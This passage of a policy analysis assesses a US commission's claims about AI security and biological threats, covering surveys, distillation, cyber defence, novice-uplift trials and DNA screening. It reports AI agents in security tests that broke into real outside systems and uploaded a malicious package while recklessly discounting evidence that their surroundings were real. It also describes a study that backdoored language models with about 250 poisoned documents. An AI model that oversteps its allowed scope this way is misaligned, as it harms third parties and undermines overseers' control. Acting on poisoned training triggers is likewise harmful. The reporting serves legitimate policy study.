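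The survey measured how prepared organisations were for attacks, not how often attacks occurred. One security analyst told the interviewers that their main problems were targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". A later survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. Many organisations may have been sensible to prioritise other problems, although few would have noticed an attack on their AI.

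A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute makes the fear of poisoning seem better founded. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They made up roughly 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

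If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model of any size, anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages can attempt it. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The experiment made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless. It did not establish that more dangerous behaviour is as easy to implant or would survive later safety training.

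### Whether distillation counts as replication

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI developers commonly do this with their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

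Distillation uses the same method as model replication, and the harm resembles what some of the surveyed companies feared. A large retailer told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it worried about someone reverse-engineering its proprietary algorithm. But the commission described attacks that deceive or compromise AI systems or make them ineffective, and the original model keeps working normally for its owner after a competitor distills it. The competitor also usually ends up with its own model that has some of the original's abilities, rather than a copy.

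Distillation therefore counts as replication because of its method, but it fits better with the commission's concerns about technology competition with China. Its importance is also disputed. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Testing the government's own AI for weaknesses, as the commission recommended, would not stop distillation, because the American companies would have to detect and block the accounts that collect the answers.

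### Defending networks

The commission wanted national security agencies to install the sensors needed to train AI to detect intruders, and then to use that AI across government networks. Parts of the military have moved in this direction. US Cyber Command asked for an increase of $117.2 million for research on data and sensors in fiscal year 2026, after requesting $21 million the year before, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025). The National Security Agency (NSA) has offered defence contractors an AI system that continually attacks their networks to find weaknesses.

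The largest known effort to use AI to find software flaws is a private one, Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It began in April 2026 to let organisations use Mythos Preview on important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by May 22. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June. The company wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and repair the flaws.

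Government agencies have been slow to make even basic security fixes. More than three-quarters of federal civilian agencies missed a deadline set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to secure their cloud services, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). The inspector general who examined the failure noted that CISA had no power to enforce its orders.

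The commission also asked for a joint cyber centre with the authority to investigate threats and coordinate responses, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021. Ma and Montgomery count more than 300 participating organisations, but it is a voluntary partnership without the investigative powers the commission wanted. It lost many of its staff in 2025, which stalled plans to add hundreds of partners. That August, ODNI announced that it would shut down its cyber intelligence centre. According to Ma and Montgomery, the closure ended monthly classified briefings for critical infrastructure operators. A law that protected companies when they shared information about attacks lapsed that October, and Congress revived it a month later, but only temporarily.

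These losses are part of a wider reversal. The commission had urged Congress to keep implementing the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations. Ma and Montgomery count 29 of the 82 original recommendations (35 percent) as fully implemented in 2025, down from 39 (48 percent) in 2024. The number nearing implementation or on track rose from 36 to 42, which means much of the loss was partial. Montgomery was the Solarium Commission's executive director and wants its proposals adopted, but the same project had reported steady improvement in earlier years.

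CISA continued to shrink in 2026. By September, about 1,000 workers had left, and three senior House Democrats proposed a full assessment of its workforce (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The agency had also stopped offering six free security assessments to critical infrastructure operators because of concerns about its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). In August, more than 200 companies signed an open letter about improving cyber defence in the age of AI. But the letter set no binding targets, and *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026) argues that customers will have to hold the signatories to it.

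### Protecting AI systems

The commission wanted a national assurance framework to help every agency work out how attackers might target its AI systems and how to defend them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, published a detailed classification of such attacks and the available defences in January 2024 and revised it in 2025. The classification covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, and NIST cautions that many defences have serious limitations. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques and real cases, much like the one Siva Kumar and colleagues had called for. Agencies now have the common vocabulary the commission wanted, but NIST's guidance is voluntary and is not a uniform programme across the national security agencies.

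The commission also suggested that the Defense Department and ODNI set up red teams that many agencies could share, because few people had the necessary skills. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023, which has published advice on deploying AI systems securely and protecting the data they learn from. In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI testing body formed a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and others to test advanced models. The task force is close to the shared expertise the commission proposed, but it was mainly meant to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The commission's red teams would have tried to break the AI systems that the government relied on.

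### Intrusions without an adversary

In 2026, AI systems broke into outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that companies disclosed several breaches that AI agents had committed during testing, including some of government websites. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from the company's cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

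These incidents involved a capability, a vulnerability and a harmful consequence, but no adversary, so they are not threats under the commission's definition. They also fall outside its distinction between AI as the means of an attack and AI as the target, because no attacker was using the AI against the real victims and nobody had attacked the AI. It would be a stretch to call the agents adversaries, because they were carrying out an assigned task in the wrong place and needed no hostile aims to cause the breaches.

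The commission discusses failures without an attacker in the seventh chapter of its report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The chapter warns that AI systems are brittle and that it is hard to know in advance where their competence ends. It recommends aggressive stress testing, monitoring systems while they run, and designing them to limit the consequences of failure. It also says that the government must be able to catch serious flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters". These recommendations are relevant to Anthropic's tests, which needed better isolation and monitoring.

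The chapter did not foresee how capable the failing system might be. It mostly describes AI that performs badly outside the conditions it was built for, whereas these agents were skilled enough to break into real systems. It also addresses the agencies that use AI for national security, not the companies that develop it. Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly limited their survey, deliberately excluding failures without a malicious attacker.

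The lack of an adversary makes little difference to the owner of a breached network, because repairing the vulnerability would have stopped the agent as well as a spy. It matters more for the government's response. Sanctions and criminal charges are meant to punish and deter people who intend harm, so they have no obvious target when a developer's test goes wrong. The Federal Trade Commission treated the matter as possible violations of consumer protection law. In October 2026, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent security incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

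## AI and biological threats

The commission made four claims under the heading of AI-enabled biotechnology. It said AI could help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen, or one that targets people with a particular genetic profile. It also said that rivals could use AI to enhance human beings, and that China could gain a lasting lead by collecting genetic data. The first two claims concern weapons, and the other two mostly concern competition. The commission cited a source only for the claim about China.

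### A deadlier pathogen

An engineered pathogen fits the commission's definition of a threat because it would combine a capability with a vulnerability that COVID-19 had just exposed. The chapter's only evidence is the pandemic, which showed how much harm a contagious disease can do but not whether AI would help anyone engineer a pathogen.

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that AI tools could design simple biological structures such as single molecules, but not a new virus from scratch. Someone would still have to make and test whatever a model designed. The conclusion about viruses needed qualifying after researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in September 2025 that an AI model had written working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and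 the researchers had started from a known virus.

Five months before the commission's final report, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence urged it to make pandemics part of its main work. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) praised the commission's special papers on COVID-19 but noted that its initial and interim reports had left out epidemics. The groups wanted more money for research on using AI to prevent and respond to pandemics, and more international cooperation on disease surveillance. Chapter 1 of the final report mentions the danger of an engineered pathogen, but neither of its biological recommendations is about detecting or treating an outbreak.

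### Weapons aimed at a genetic profile

The commission called a pathogen that targets a genetic profile "the ultimate range and reach weapon". *Is all fair in biological warfare?*, an ethics paper from 2009, had already warned that weapons against particular ethnic groups might soon be possible.

The most detailed assessment, *Scientific Risk Assessment of Genetic Weapon Systems* (Pilch, Luster and colleagues, 2021), appeared six months after the commission's report. It was a year-long study of whether China or Russia could build a genetic weapon against Americans, and a panel of scientists from industry and universities reviewed its findings. It concluded that it would be very hard to target one population without harming others, because genetic markers that are common in one population usually occur in its neighbours too, and markers unique to a population are usually rare within it.

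Suppose 90 percent of a group of one million people carry a marker, and 20 percent of a neighbouring population of ten million also carry it. A weapon that worked on everyone with the marker would harm 900,000 of its intended victims and two million other people. Requiring several markers at once would spare more outsiders but also miss more of the intended victims.

Pilch and colleagues judged that the ethnic diversity of Americans largely removes the strategic benefit of such a weapon. An attacker also could not test it on a representative population and would have more reliable ways to do harm. They thought it might suit a covert assassination better than an attack on a population. But they expected the technical barriers to erode over five to 15 years or more, partly because AI could help find links in genetic data. The National Academies had similarly concluded in 2020 that the obstacles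 were considerable but the possibility was worth monitoring.

The commission was therefore right that AI "may" make such a weapon possible. But listing the weapon among threats that "already have been, or soon will be" used against the United States is hard to justify, because nobody had the capability and the country's diversity made it less vulnerable than most countries.

China's Ministry of State Security has since made a similar accusation against unnamed countries. It alleged, without giving details, that they had armed themselves with weapons that target human genes, according to Bela in the South China Morning Post.

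### Human enhancement and China's genetic data

The commission wrote that AI could "optimize" people's intelligence and physical attributes, and that America's competitors were more likely to take risks and ignore ethical norms. It cited no source for either claim. Human enhancement also doesn't fit the commission's definition of a threat, because the chapter describes no American vulnerability that an enhanced population would exploit.

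Editing genes to increase intelligence would also be scientifically difficult, because thousands of genetic variants influence it, most of them very slightly. The contrast between countries is also less clear than the commission suggested. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for creating the first gene-edited babies, and by 2025 American start-ups were selling embryo tests that included predictions of intelligence.

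The commission had more evidence about genetic data. It cited BGI Group, a Chinese sequencing company that built and runs China's national genetic database. Citing Reuters, the commission reported that by June 2020 BGI had supplied more than 35 million COVID-19 test kits to 180 countries and built 58 testing laboratories in 18 of them. It wrote that this "potentially" gave the company access to genetic data from abroad. The laboratories are more concerning than the kits, because selling a kit to a foreign hospital does not in itself send anyone's DNA to China.

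Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes a Chinese five-year plan that called for the country to become a "biotech superpower", and attributes BGI's market position partly to subsidies that let it charge below-market rates. Genetic data becomes a threat in the commission's sense if an intelligence service uses it against a particular person, not if a rival uses it to develop better medicines. Pilch and colleagues mention extortion as one possible use, and argue that genetic data needs protection whether or not a genetic weapon is feasible, since nobody can take it back once it has been shared.

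### Novices and chatbots

The biological part of the chapter is about states, especially China. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the main concern became that a general-purpose chatbot might help someone with little training make a biological weapon. A state with expert virologists needs help with new science, whereas a novice needs help with things that experts already know, so the research on novices provides little evidence for or against the commission's claim.

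AI models now do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, contains questions about practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the test, even in their own specialities.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They gave 57 people sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the participants were not using them as well as they could have.

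In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

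The trial does not rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially, but it probably did not produce the fourfold improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based problems.

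Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on seeing when something has gone wrong, which may be easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Projects with more steps are also more likely to fail. If a project has five steps and a novice has a 55 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 5 percent. An AI model that guaranteed success at one step would raise this to 9 percent, while one that raised the chance at every step to 70 percent would raise it to 17 percent. A modest benefit at every step could therefore matter more than a large benefit at one.

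The trial's result may already be out of date, since it tested models from mid-2025 and people are getting better at using them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

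### Developers' safeguards

AI developers added safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had, including filters that block dangerous biological requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic decided this partly because its own tests had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic called the protections a precaution because it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July.

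Neither study of novices is a good test of these safeguards. Almost 90 percent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, but only 11 percent used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off, so the filters can't explain the small effect their trial found.

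### What practitioners expect

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and experts, but only 25 chose to answer the section on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 52 percent thought AI favoured attackers in this field and 12 percent thought it favoured defenders. About 70 percent believed AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within three years.

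Opinions differed on how much AI's ability to design pathogens matters. Some found it alarming, while others thought that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen was still the hard part. Opinions also differed on whether small groups or states were the greater danger.

The 52 percent figure represents 13 of the survey's 25 respondents. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, recruited through professional networks and acknowledged that its sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey, six years after co-writing the submission about pandemics. The results show what some specialists worry about, but they are weak evidence of how large the risk is.

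### Biodefence strategy and the response to BGI

The commission wanted a broader National Biodefense Strategy that covered human enhancement, the malicious use of genetic data, and competitors' use of biotechnology. The Biden administration issued a new strategy in October 2022, but it focused on natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. Its goals included developing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The strategy was much closer to what the three research groups had requested than to the commission's proposal.

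The commission also wanted biosecurity to have a higher profile in the national security agencies. Congress has since ordered the intelligence community's biosecurity centre to close. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026) concluded that the country's biosecurity tools had not kept pace with technology.

Officials began warning the public about BGI before NSCAI published its report. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued a fact sheet in February 2021 about China's collection of Americans' health and genetic data. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose April 2025 report warned that China was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. That report develops NSCAI's concern about competition and deals much less with the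 risk of an attack.

The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, turned the warnings into restrictions by limiting the federal government's dealings with biotechnology companies of concern and with contractors that use their equipment or services for government work. The Pentagon added BGI to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). The BIOSECURE Act mainly governs federal money and does not stop a private laboratory with no federal business from using BGI, so the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, overstated its reach when he said it would protect Americans' medical data from the company. The Justice Department's restrictions on bulk data sales, which cover genetic data, address the commission's concern more directly.

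In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from BGI and two affiliates. Tang (2026) reported in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that the ban was over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, not genetic data. BGI denied the allegations.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Commercial suppliers of custom DNA can check whether a customer is legitimate and whether an order resembles part of a dangerous pathogen. Chapter 1 doesn't propose such checks. They make most sense against an individual or small group that needs a supplier, since a state could make DNA in its own laboratories.

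The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, replacing a framework from 2024. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with a system that the standards agency NIST has tested. New machines must block any job that such a system has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

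Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one of many necessary measures and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Respondents to the practitioner survey had similar priorities. When asked which use of AI would most reduce biological and chemical threats, nine of the 25 chose detecting outbreaks early and five chose screening DNA orders.

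The policy does not cover companies, laboratories or individuals without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for universal screening, wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier in the American market. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply in order to sell to American customers.
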